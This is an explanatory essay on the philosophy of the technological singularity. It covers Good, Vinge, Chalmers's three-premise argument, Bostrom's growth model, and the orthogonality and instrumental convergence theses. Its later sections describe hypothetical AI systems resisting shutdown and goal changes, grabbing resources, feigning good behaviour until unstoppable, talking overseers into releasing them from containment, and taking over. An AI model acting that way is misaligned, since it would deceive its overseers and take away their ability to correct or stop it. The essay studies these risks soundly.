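# The technological singularity in philosophy: arguments for and against it, and what they mean for the ethics of AI

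## What the singularity is supposed to be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and begin to design even more intelligent machines, so that change becomes too fast for humans to follow. Some who expect it hope it will end disease and poverty, others fear it will cause human extinction, and many philosophers and scientists doubt that it will happen. Mathematicians discussed a similar idea in the 1950s, a science fiction writer gave it its present name in the early 1980s, and academic philosophers paid it little attention until about 2010.

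### The word and the idea

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. He gives this only one sentence, which concerns technology in general rather than thinking machines, and he does not say which of the two men used the word. Later writers who credit von Neumann with a forecast are reading a good deal into that sentence.

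Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea of machines overtaking human intelligence to Alan Turing and the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1951 Turing expected that machines, once they could think, would soon surpass human powers and eventually take control, and Good was writing of an "explosion" by 1959. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, gave the argument in the form people still quote. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last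 invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations of the passage omit that condition. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine by the end of the twentieth century, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, gave the singularity its name. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry has no citation earlier than his short piece in the magazine *Omni* of January 1983. In that piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. He also complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century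 ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to remain understandable.

Ten years later, Vinge made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He differed from von Neumann in treating superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, even fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches. He allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might level off well short of the brain's computing power, and the world would get a golden age followed by an end of progress.

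The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition does not mention intelligence, and it describes a period, whereas Vinge had described an event. But Kurzweil's account also includes Good's mechanism. The book's website presents the merger of people with their technology as only a precursor, after which nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself in ever faster cycles.

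### Three meanings

By this time the one word covered several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into schools.

The *accelerating change* school, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological change speeds up further change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Those who hold the strong form of this view also claim that progress follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict fairly exact dates for future inventions.

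The *event horizon* school is Vinge's view that human brains have produced every human achievement so far, so once technology produces better minds, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. In the strong form of this view, the future then becomes completely unpredictable, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being as smart as it is. For example, anyone who could predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play chess as well as Deep Blue.

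The *intelligence explosion* school takes its argument from I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, and if that technology improves intelligence, the improved intelligence can produce still better technology. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

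Yudkowsky argued that the moderate versions support one another while the strong versions conflict. Extending today's curves to the year 2099 involves predicting what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong event horizon thesis. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after those minds arrive, which contradicts the strong explosion thesis. The distinction matters for critics as well. A slowdown in computer hardware would undermine Kurzweil's dates but leave Good's reasoning largely intact. Proof that people could foresee some of what superhuman minds would do would count against Vinge's horizon but barely affect the other two.

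In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core sense, which lies between these two, to be an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

Here, *singularity* means a break in human history caused by an intelligence explosion. An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth of machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more capable one. It happens through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems improve themselves or their successors. Chalmers uses *AI+* for AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He uses *AI++*, or *superintelligence*, for AI far beyond that, and suggests a gap at least as wide as the one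 between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Many people use *singularity* more loosely. When Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he was describing accelerating change, one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point.

Some authors expect the superhuman minds to be human ones. Vinge listed several routes, including computers that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) attributes much of the dispute to confusion between a singularity of artificial minds, which authors tend to fear, and one of enhanced humans, which they tend to welcome. The hope for enhanced humans belongs to *transhumanism*, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits.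 The *extended mind* thesis holds that tools outside the skull, such as a notebook, can literally be parts of a person's mind. *Uploading* means transferring a mind from a brain to a computer. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes doing this either by replacing the brain part by part over time or by scanning it and loading the result into a machine. Fears about artificial minds usually concern *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

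### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

All three schools speak of acceleration, but the word covers large differences in growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows by 2 percent a year could be growing linearly or exponentially. If the growth is linear, the quantity gains 0.02 every year and takes about 50,000 years to reach 1,000. If the growth is exponential, it gains 2 percent of its current value each year, so it doubles about every 35 years and reaches 1,000 in about 350. A higher rate shortens that time, but the growth is still exponential. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, so a quantity that doubles every two years needs about 20 years.

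In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to the size, so the quantity grows at 4 percent a year when it reaches 2 and at 20 percent when it reaches 10. If x is the size, starting at 1, and t is the number of years elapsed, then dx/dt = 0.02x², and the solution is x = 1/(1 − t/50). The quantity reaches 2 after 25 years, 10 after 45 years, and 1,000 about 18 days before the 50-year mark. At exactly 50 years the formula divides by zero, and mathematicians call such a point a singularity. An exponential curve, however steep, never has one because it gives a finite value for every date.

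Chalmers takes an example of hyperbolic growth from an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and that the workers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers concedes that this is physically impossible, but he claims that speed and intelligence might still rise to their physical limits, and he sees no reason to think that human brains are near those limits.

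The best-known example of hyperbolic growth in real data is the human population, which doubled in ever shorter spans over much of history. The essay *1960* gives a simplified series in which the population starts at 100 million in AD 1 and doubles after 1,000 years, then 500, 250, 125 and so on, becoming infinite by the year 2000. Heinz von Foerster fitted such a curve to the actual record and got 2026, naming Friday 13 November largely as a joke. Falling fertility broke the trend long before that, as *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) notes. A more basic obstacle, which *1960* points out, is that even in ideal conditions a population can hardly do more than double in each generation, so its doubling time cannot shrink to zero.

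In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord generalizes that obstacle. He shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, falls rapidly towards zero. For AI, this is the time a system needs to produce its successor. Ord also describes a neglected middle class of curves that outgrow every exponential but never become infinite. A growth rate that doubled each decade, from 2 percent to 4 to 8, would produce one. An earlier survey, Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), found that even small increasing returns (output rising more than in proportion to input) tend to produce radical growth. The two results are compatible, since growth can be radical and finite. Literally infinite growth looks harder to reach than the name "singularity"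 suggests, but the core sense of the term does not require it.

A short stretch of data seldom shows which curve growth is following. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil observes that a brief piece of an exponential looks like a straight line, and he blames this for the "intuitive linear" view of the future. Similarly, the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, though the curve eventually levels off. *Models of singularity* (2011) lists a usage in which the singularity is the midpoint of a logistic curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. Yudkowsky had already complained that a similar definition came with no premises and no conclusion.

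### Philosophers take up the subject

Chalmers remarked in 2010 that few philosophers and cognitive scientists had taken much interest in the singularity, though one would expect them to. Good's paper had gone largely unappreciated, and the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and the workshops of a small independent institute. Chalmers's article, which grew out of an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, set out the reasoning as a short argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one was false. He thought the subject worth studying even if a singularity was unlikely, because so much might be gained or lost and because it raises old questions about intelligence, value and personal identity.

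The article appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Awret (2012) recounts in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed on a symposium at a party that closed a consciousness conference in Tucson in 2010, and that the commentaries they received filled two special issues. Of the 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted in *The Singularity: A Reply* about four that wholeheartedly thought a singularity likely, eleven or so that leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that rejected the idea outright. He left out one paper, which was about consciousness. He added that only three of the seven outright sceptics engaged his premises in detail. The count is not a poll of expert opinion, since the journal had invited many of the contributors and others had chosen to submit. But AI researchers were among both the firmest believers and the firmest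 sceptics, so the disagreement was not between philosophers and engineers.

A second collection, *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), arose from conference sessions that Eden organised in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010. He edited it with James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. The editors asked known critics to write a short rebuttal to each essay and gave one part of the book to opponents of the idea. Eden concluded from this work that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements (acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence) and that one can deny them separately. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepted acceleration and superintelligence but not discontinuity, and saw the change as one more step in a long cosmic sequence.

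### What critics mean by "speculative"

Chalmers suspected that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had kept academics away, and Eden reports that critics dismiss the claims as speculative, empirically unsound or even pseudo-scientific. Critics who call the idea speculative may be making quite different complaints.

A critic may mean that a singularity is *improbable*. A defender can answer that claim only by giving reasons to think a singularity is more likely than the critic believes.

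The complaint may instead be that the prediction is unsupported by evidence, because the record of growth, or of AI research, does not justify it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since a claim can lack evidence and still be fairly probable. Nobody has evidence that the number of trees in the Amazon is even, but the probability that it is even is about one half. The lack of evidence is a serious problem for anyone who names a date, and much less of a problem for someone who says only that a singularity could happen. Chalmers's numbered premises partly answer the objection by showing which claims need evidence, but a valid argument does not provide evidence for its own premises.

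The third complaint is that the idea is *unfit to guide ethics*, whatever the probability of a singularity. Critics argue either that the topic draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, or that nobody can reason reliably about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. They call such reasoning *speculative ethics*. In the symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important to talk about, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. If there is even a 1 percent chance of a singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, which leaves thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. This reply grants a low probability for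 the sake of argument, so it can succeed even if the first complaint is correct. It is a weaker answer to the doubt about reliability, because Chalmers allows that the hundred people might not improve the outcome and says only that nobody can judge whether they would without doing a good deal of the thinking first.

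## The argument that machines will design their way to superintelligence

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in only a few sentences. He assumed that people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and from that machine he inferred a series of better ones without considering how much each would improve on the last. Chalmers supplied the missing steps and argued for each separately.

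### Three premises

His argument has three premises, which he calls equivalence, extension and amplification. The first is that there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and the third is that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++.

Each premise has a loose time frame. AI will arrive "before long" (within centuries), and each later step will follow "soon after" (within decades). Many advocates had promised a singularity within decades, but Chalmers chose longer periods so that a cautious reader could accept his premises. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance of arriving before 2100. He put little weight on forecasts from computer hardware because he thought the main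 bottleneck was software.

Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could do this. The definition has to be narrow, because if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. A discovery that nothing can be much more intelligent than a human would make one of the premises false rather than count as a defeater. The conclusion is therefore mainly about what people and machines will be able to do, and it becomes a forecast only if one also thinks that nothing will stop them from doing it.

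For the equivalence premise, Chalmers relies mainly on brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce its rough patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argue that ordinary computation cannot capture human thought. Chalmers answers that AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains depend on unusual physical processes, engineers could in principle use those processes too. He thinks the evidence is against the view that something nonphysical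 steers the brain and cannot be copied, but he does not claim to have ruled it out.

A second argument for the same premise appeals to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. In the symposium, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who asks how hard it is to produce lives on such a planet. Its evolution here may therefore be weak evidence of the difficulty. In his reply, Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary to emulation, both for this reason and because artificial evolution might need more complexity than people can reproduce. As a rough timetable for emulation, he expected good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allowed a second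 century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third for the body and its surroundings.

The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the process does not produce more intelligent children. A computer program usually is extendible, and so is a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. Brain emulation best supports the first premise, but it does not support the extension premise by itself, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than a rougher one. Chalmers suggests that emulated researchers, running at high speed or in large numbers, would help to find an extendible method. This seems plausible, and the premise is modest, since AI+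 only has to be more intelligent than the most intelligent human. To deny the premise, one would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near a peak, or that the limit of human design ability happens to fall at exactly the human level.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise comes from Good, and Chalmers turns it into an argument by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system AIₙ in the series can create a successor, AIₙ₊₁, that exceeds it by at least δ, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence, including superintelligence.

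This depends on how much extra design ability each gain in intelligence brings. The *proportionality thesis* is the claim that increases in intelligence bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers and every later generation repeats the gain. After n generations, intelligence is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level, passing a hundred times that level in the 49th generation. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the first four generations raise intelligence to about 1.20 times the starting level, and all later generations, however many there are, raise it only to about 1.21 times. There is no intelligence explosion in this second series, even though every machine designs one better than itself, as Good said it would.

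Gains can also shrink more slowly. If the nth gain is 10 percent divided by n, the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. Growth then has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes about 60 billion billion generations. So it is not enough to argue that growth has no upper limit. The gains have to stay fairly large until machines reach superintelligence.

In the symposium, Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller steps may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out by requiring each step to be at least δ. The argument therefore remains valid, but, as he acknowledged, one can still doubt its premise that such steps will keep coming. He was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries examined the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

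Chalmers's own evidence for the thesis is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, can separate the inventor of a computer from someone who invents nothing important. This shows that a little extra talent can sometimes matter a great deal to a design, but not that such gains continue generation after generation, when the easier improvements may already have been made. The philosopher David Thorstad raises doubts of this sort in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers's fallback argument is that a machine that did in one second what hundreds of brilliant scientists did in the five years of the Manhattan Project would be far beyond people, even if its methods of thinking were no better than theirs.

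A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences, at Berkeley, offered a useful test of this reasoning. Suppose a superteacher is a teacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Teachers teach other teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument copies Good's almost line by line, yet hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers suggests that it fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and because human brains can absorb only so much. Defenders of the original argument can reply that hardware and software have no such fixed capacity. They may well be right, but Good's reasoning does not establish this claim about how AI design works.

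The argument also faces a difficulty about scale. The same series of machines can improve by a steady percentage on one measure of intelligence but only by a steady amount on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Ord, writing for Forethought, gives the example of chess computers. Their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chalmers accepts that his argument will fail on some scales, and he restricts it to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. This restriction is fair, but ordinary judgements give little help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

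### The argument without "intelligence"

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers restates the argument using two cognitive capacities instead. The first, G, is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. The second, H, is a capacity people care about that must rise if G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build systems that program better than they do, then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it.

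In the formal version of the argument, G(x) is system x's level of the capacity, and G′(x) is the highest level of G that x can build into another system. G is self-amplifying under two conditions. People must be able to build something with more G than they have, and whenever one later system has more G than another, its G′ must be higher by at least the same ratio. If people can build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability, that system can build one with 1.21 times, and so on. The link between G and a second capacity, H, can be much looser. It requires only that each level of H can be reached with a high enough level of G. In one of Chalmers's illustrations, a hundredfold rise in H needs a thousandfold rise in G. At 10 percent a generation, that takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G.

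The restatement removes the need for a general theory of intelligence, but for each capacity of interest it raises a separate question of whether that capacity is linked to programming ability. Skill in mathematics may be, while wisdom and the ability to make peace may not. Chalmers notes that the link can also be indirect. Better designers are not obviously happier, but they may be better at designing happy systems, and if they choose to do so, happiness could explode in machines off the main line of descent. The formal condition would still hold if each small gain in political judgement took a millionfold rise in programming ability, but the result would be of little practical interest.

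### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. A *structural* obstacle would mean that no interesting capacity is self-amplifying. One possibility is that human intelligence is close to the upper limit, but he thinks this is unlikely because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached it. Another is that people can't build anything better than themselves, and against this he appeals to his case for AI and AI+. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, for the reasons already given. Designers who proceed by small improvements could also get stuck at a point where every small change makes the design worse. He replies that they could get past such points by "hill-leaping", which means spotting a better design some distance away and going straight to it.

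A *correlation* obstacle would arise if some capacity grew explosively but the capacities people care about did not. Chalmers considers this an open question, but suspects that enough capacities will increase together to make an explosion interesting.

*Manifestation* obstacles are the defeaters, which Chalmers thinks are the most serious obstacles. Some are situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources. He points out that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of something, but he expects the available energy to last for many generations of AI+. The others are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, or may prevent others from building it. AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judge that successors would not be in their interest.

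Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and he seems to reach this view largely by elimination. He has at least a first answer to each structural obstacle and to the shortage of resources, but no general argument about what people or future machines will want. He does not think motivational defeaters are certain or even clearly probable. When he discussed the matter at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. One AI+ that strongly wanted more intelligent successors might be enough to start an explosion if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to hold back a later one. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Hutter (2012) agrees that disinclination is the most likely defeater but does not think it very likely. He compares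 halting AI research or the development of faster computers with the slow politics of climate change, and he suggests that a singularity may already be unavoidable.

### Bostrom's growth model

The proportionality thesis compares one generation of machines with the next, so it does not say how long the process takes. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, puts time into the account. He avoids the word "singularity", which he thinks has collected too many meanings, and writes the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

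rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. At first, people supply nearly all of it. Bostrom's *crossover* is the point at which the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined.

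If recalcitrance is constant and the system does all the work, intelligence grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to its current level. The proportionality thesis would produce the same curve if every generation took the same length of time. Bostrom's more dramatic example assumes that recalcitrance falls. Before crossover, constant outside effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with the historical growth of computing power combined with advances in software. For constant effort to produce exponential growth, each further unit of intelligence must be easier to gain than the last, with recalcitrance falling in inverse proportion to intelligence. Bostrom supposes that this continues after crossover, when the machine adds its own effort.

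Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at crossover, and let t be the number of months since then. The model becomes

dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k = ln 2 / 18 per month.

Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for outside effort and the I for the system's own. The solution is I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18)). Intelligence first doubles when 2^(t/18) equals 4/3, which is after 7.5 months, the figure Bostrom gives. At 18 months the denominator is zero and intelligence is infinite. It reaches a thousand times its starting level less than a day before that. Bostrom expects the assumption about recalcitrance to fail as the machine approaches physical limits, if not earlier. The model also assumes that improvements feed back instantly, so Ord's result about generation times applies. If each round of improvement took even a week, the curve could be extremely steep but would never reach infinity.

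Most of the dramatic effect comes from the assumption about recalcitrance. The table changes only that assumption and keeps everything else in the example the same, including the speed of growth at crossover.

| Recalcitrance after crossover | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | about 13½ years |
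| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 15.4 months | about 2,150 years |

The three cases look fairly similar for the first year and then differ enormously. Bostrom arrives at the first row partly by assuming that outside effort stayed roughly constant while capacity doubled. If the number of researchers and their funding were also growing, the same record of progress is compatible with constant or even rising recalcitrance. Bostrom offers the example only as an illustration and says nobody yet knows the shape of the curve in the region that matters. He gives some reasons to expect recalcitrance to drop near the human level. Once a human-level program exists, its owners might quickly buy more hardware for it, and it could absorb the contents of the internet. He concludes that the transition from human level to superintelligence looks more likely to take a few years or less than to take decades,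 though he does not rule out the slower transition. The equation fits all three rows equally well, so it cannot support this conclusion.

### What the first systems should value

If the argument is even roughly right, the first AI+ systems matter much more than most inventions, because they will design their successors and may pass on their aims. Chalmers asks what values people should want these systems to have. He uses "values" broadly, to cover goals, desires and preferences, and admits that the word may not suit minds very different from human ones.

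An emulated or enhanced human would start with human values. These are imperfect, but people at least know their imperfections, so Chalmers thinks this route is safer from the standpoint of human self-interest. A designed system would have no human values unless someone supplied them. If it were made to value the fulfilment of human wishes, whatever they are, it might fulfil them by changing what people wish for. If it were made to value the same things that people value, it might compete with people for them. A programmer can sometimes write a goal directly into a system, but a system that learns gets its values only indirectly, through the behaviour its trainers reward. Chalmers worries most about artificial evolution, because systems that survived by reproducing successfully are unlikely to defer to another species.

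Chalmers also argues that indifference could be as dangerous as hostility. If a very powerful system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, people could not expect to survive in the long run. If it valued all conscious or intelligent life equally, their chances would be unclear. Even good values might not last through many generations of systems. In an emergency, for example, a system might have to build a powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it matters more that AI systems obey the law than that they share human values. Chalmers replies that a system much more powerful than people, with different values, would have little reason to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

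Yudkowsky's answer is *provably friendly AI*, a design with a mathematical proof that the system, and everything it builds, will keep certain benign values. Chalmers regards this as an ideal to aim for but doubts that the first AI+ will come with such a proof. He also considers keeping early systems in a sealed virtual world until people have studied them. A perfect seal is impossible, because even watching the system lets information out, and a superintelligence that understood its watchers could probably persuade them to release it. He still recommends the precaution for early systems, which might not be clever enough to escape.

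These proposals assume that what is good for humans is the right standard, which Chalmers does not think is obvious. He separates what is good for oneself and the people one cares about from what is good from a neutral standpoint. If machines replaced humanity entirely, that would be bad for us and the people we care about, but he says it might be good from a neutral standpoint if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. He leaves the question open.

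### Whether greater intelligence brings better morals

Superintelligence would be less worrying if a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out how to behave well. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason can lead an agent to good values. David Hume held that an agent can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what it wants, but that reason does not determine what to want. If he is right, a machine could have any level of intelligence and any values. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

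Chalmers observes that if morality follows from rationality, as Kant held, and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a morality explosion with it. Designers would then lose some control, because later systems might reject the values they were given if they judged them irrational. The hopeful conclusion could also fail in several ways. Intelligence may not go with rationality, and Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, so a machine could be brilliant at science and engineering without being rational in that sense. Even a perfectly moral machine might not be good for humans, if it decided that a neutral standpoint favoured replacing them. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that rationality does not determine values, but says he cannot be certain.

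Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the *orthogonality thesis*, which is close to Hume's thesis but narrower. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, that is, something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill in prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A follower of Kant could therefore accept the thesis and still deny that a clever machine with monstrous goals is fully rational, though the machine would be just as dangerous.

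Another objection to the orthogonality thesis combines *moral realism*, the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, with the claim that nobody can fully understand a moral truth without feeling moved to act on it. If both are true, some combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Without the second claim the objection fails, since a machine might know the moral facts and not care. Many philosophers doubt that claim, partly because some people seem to know that something is wrong and yet not be moved at all. The mathematician Häggström (2018) examines this objection and three others in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

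The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It removes one reason for confidence, the belief that a superintelligence would have to be good. But it does not establish how likely a real project is to produce a machine with harmful goals, and it does not imply that designers can easily give a machine whatever goal they choose. An argument that superintelligence would be dangerous also needs an account of what machines with various goals would do.

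### The case for existential risk

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, acquire resources and avoid damage "unless explicitly counteracted", even if their goals are harmless. He argued that nearly all of them will also protect their goals from change. Bostrom developed the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal.

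A machine whose only final goal is to prove mathematical theorems would have reasons to preserve and improve itself, even without a fear of death or a wish for power. It would prove more theorems if it kept running, so it would have a reason to avoid being switched off. It would also prove more if that were still its goal next year, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from giving it another one. More computers and better algorithms would help too, so it would have a reason to acquire them.

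The thesis also gives reasons both for and against expecting Chalmers's motivational defeaters. The advantage of better algorithms gives an AI+ a reason to improve itself, which makes an explosion more likely. But a machine that wants to protect its goals has a reason not to build a more powerful successor until it is sure the successor will share them. If AI+ systems find it as hard as people do to ensure this, some may decide to wait.

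Bostrom combines these ideas to argue that an existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The first superintelligence might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. The orthogonality thesis implies that nobody can assume its final goals will include human welfare. Instrumental convergence implies that, whatever those goals were, it would probably want resources and would resist interference, so it might have reason to act against people, who use resources and might interfere. Yudkowsky reasons in much the same way, and neither writer thinks the danger requires malice from the machine. Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

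The first step depends on the speed of the explosion. Bostrom looked at six technologies in which the great powers raced one another, including nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles, and found that the nearest rival was between one month and five years behind. If the rise to superintelligence took only days, even a one-month lead would be decisive. If it took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. At speeds between these, acceleration can widen the leader's advantage. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human level to crossover and another three to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach superintelligence three months before its rival reached crossover. The argument is therefore much stronger if the top row of the table is correct than if the bottom row is.

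Bostrom describes several ways a project could go wrong even if its builders meant well. In a *perverse instantiation*, the machine does what its instructions literally require in a way that nobody wanted. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. In *infrastructure profusion*, the machine turns a large part of the accessible universe into equipment for some modest goal, such as making paperclips or repeatedly checking a calculation. In a *treacherous turn*, a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, since misbehaviour would lead people to correct it or shut it down, and acts on its real goals only once nobody can stop it. This is harder to guard against, because good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom thinks humanity may get only one chance, because a superintelligence with the wrong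 goals would prevent people from changing them.

"Default" means what happens if nobody solves the problem of control, and Bostrom does not say that the problem is insoluble. People have an advantage because they build the machine, and he devotes much of the book to ways of limiting what it can do or shaping its goals. His argument does not give a probability of catastrophe, which would require estimates of how likely an intelligence explosion is, how large a lead it would produce, and how often serious attempts to give a machine good goals would fail. He expects many of the book's points to be wrong, but he thinks the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now has less support than his own.

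Some of the concern remains even if growth is slower and no machine takes over. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. Larger jumps between systems would also give society less opportunity to learn from those of intermediate power, and a single system with bad goals could corrupt all its successors. Hutter shows how people could lose out simply through competition for materials. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which more and more matter becomes computers. People could watch an inward explosion from outside, although they would soon stop understanding it. He thinks they would have to flee an outward one, and that it would eventually catch them.

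Controlling AI would not settle every ethical question either. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners would give them enormous power, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by such people as a danger separate from a takeover by machines. It also covers how the world would deal with new weapons, what rights digital beings should have, and who should own resources in space. Because an intelligence explosion would be so fast, people might have to settle these questions in a few years instead of the generations they would normally expect to have.

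## The transhumanist view: minds already extended by technology

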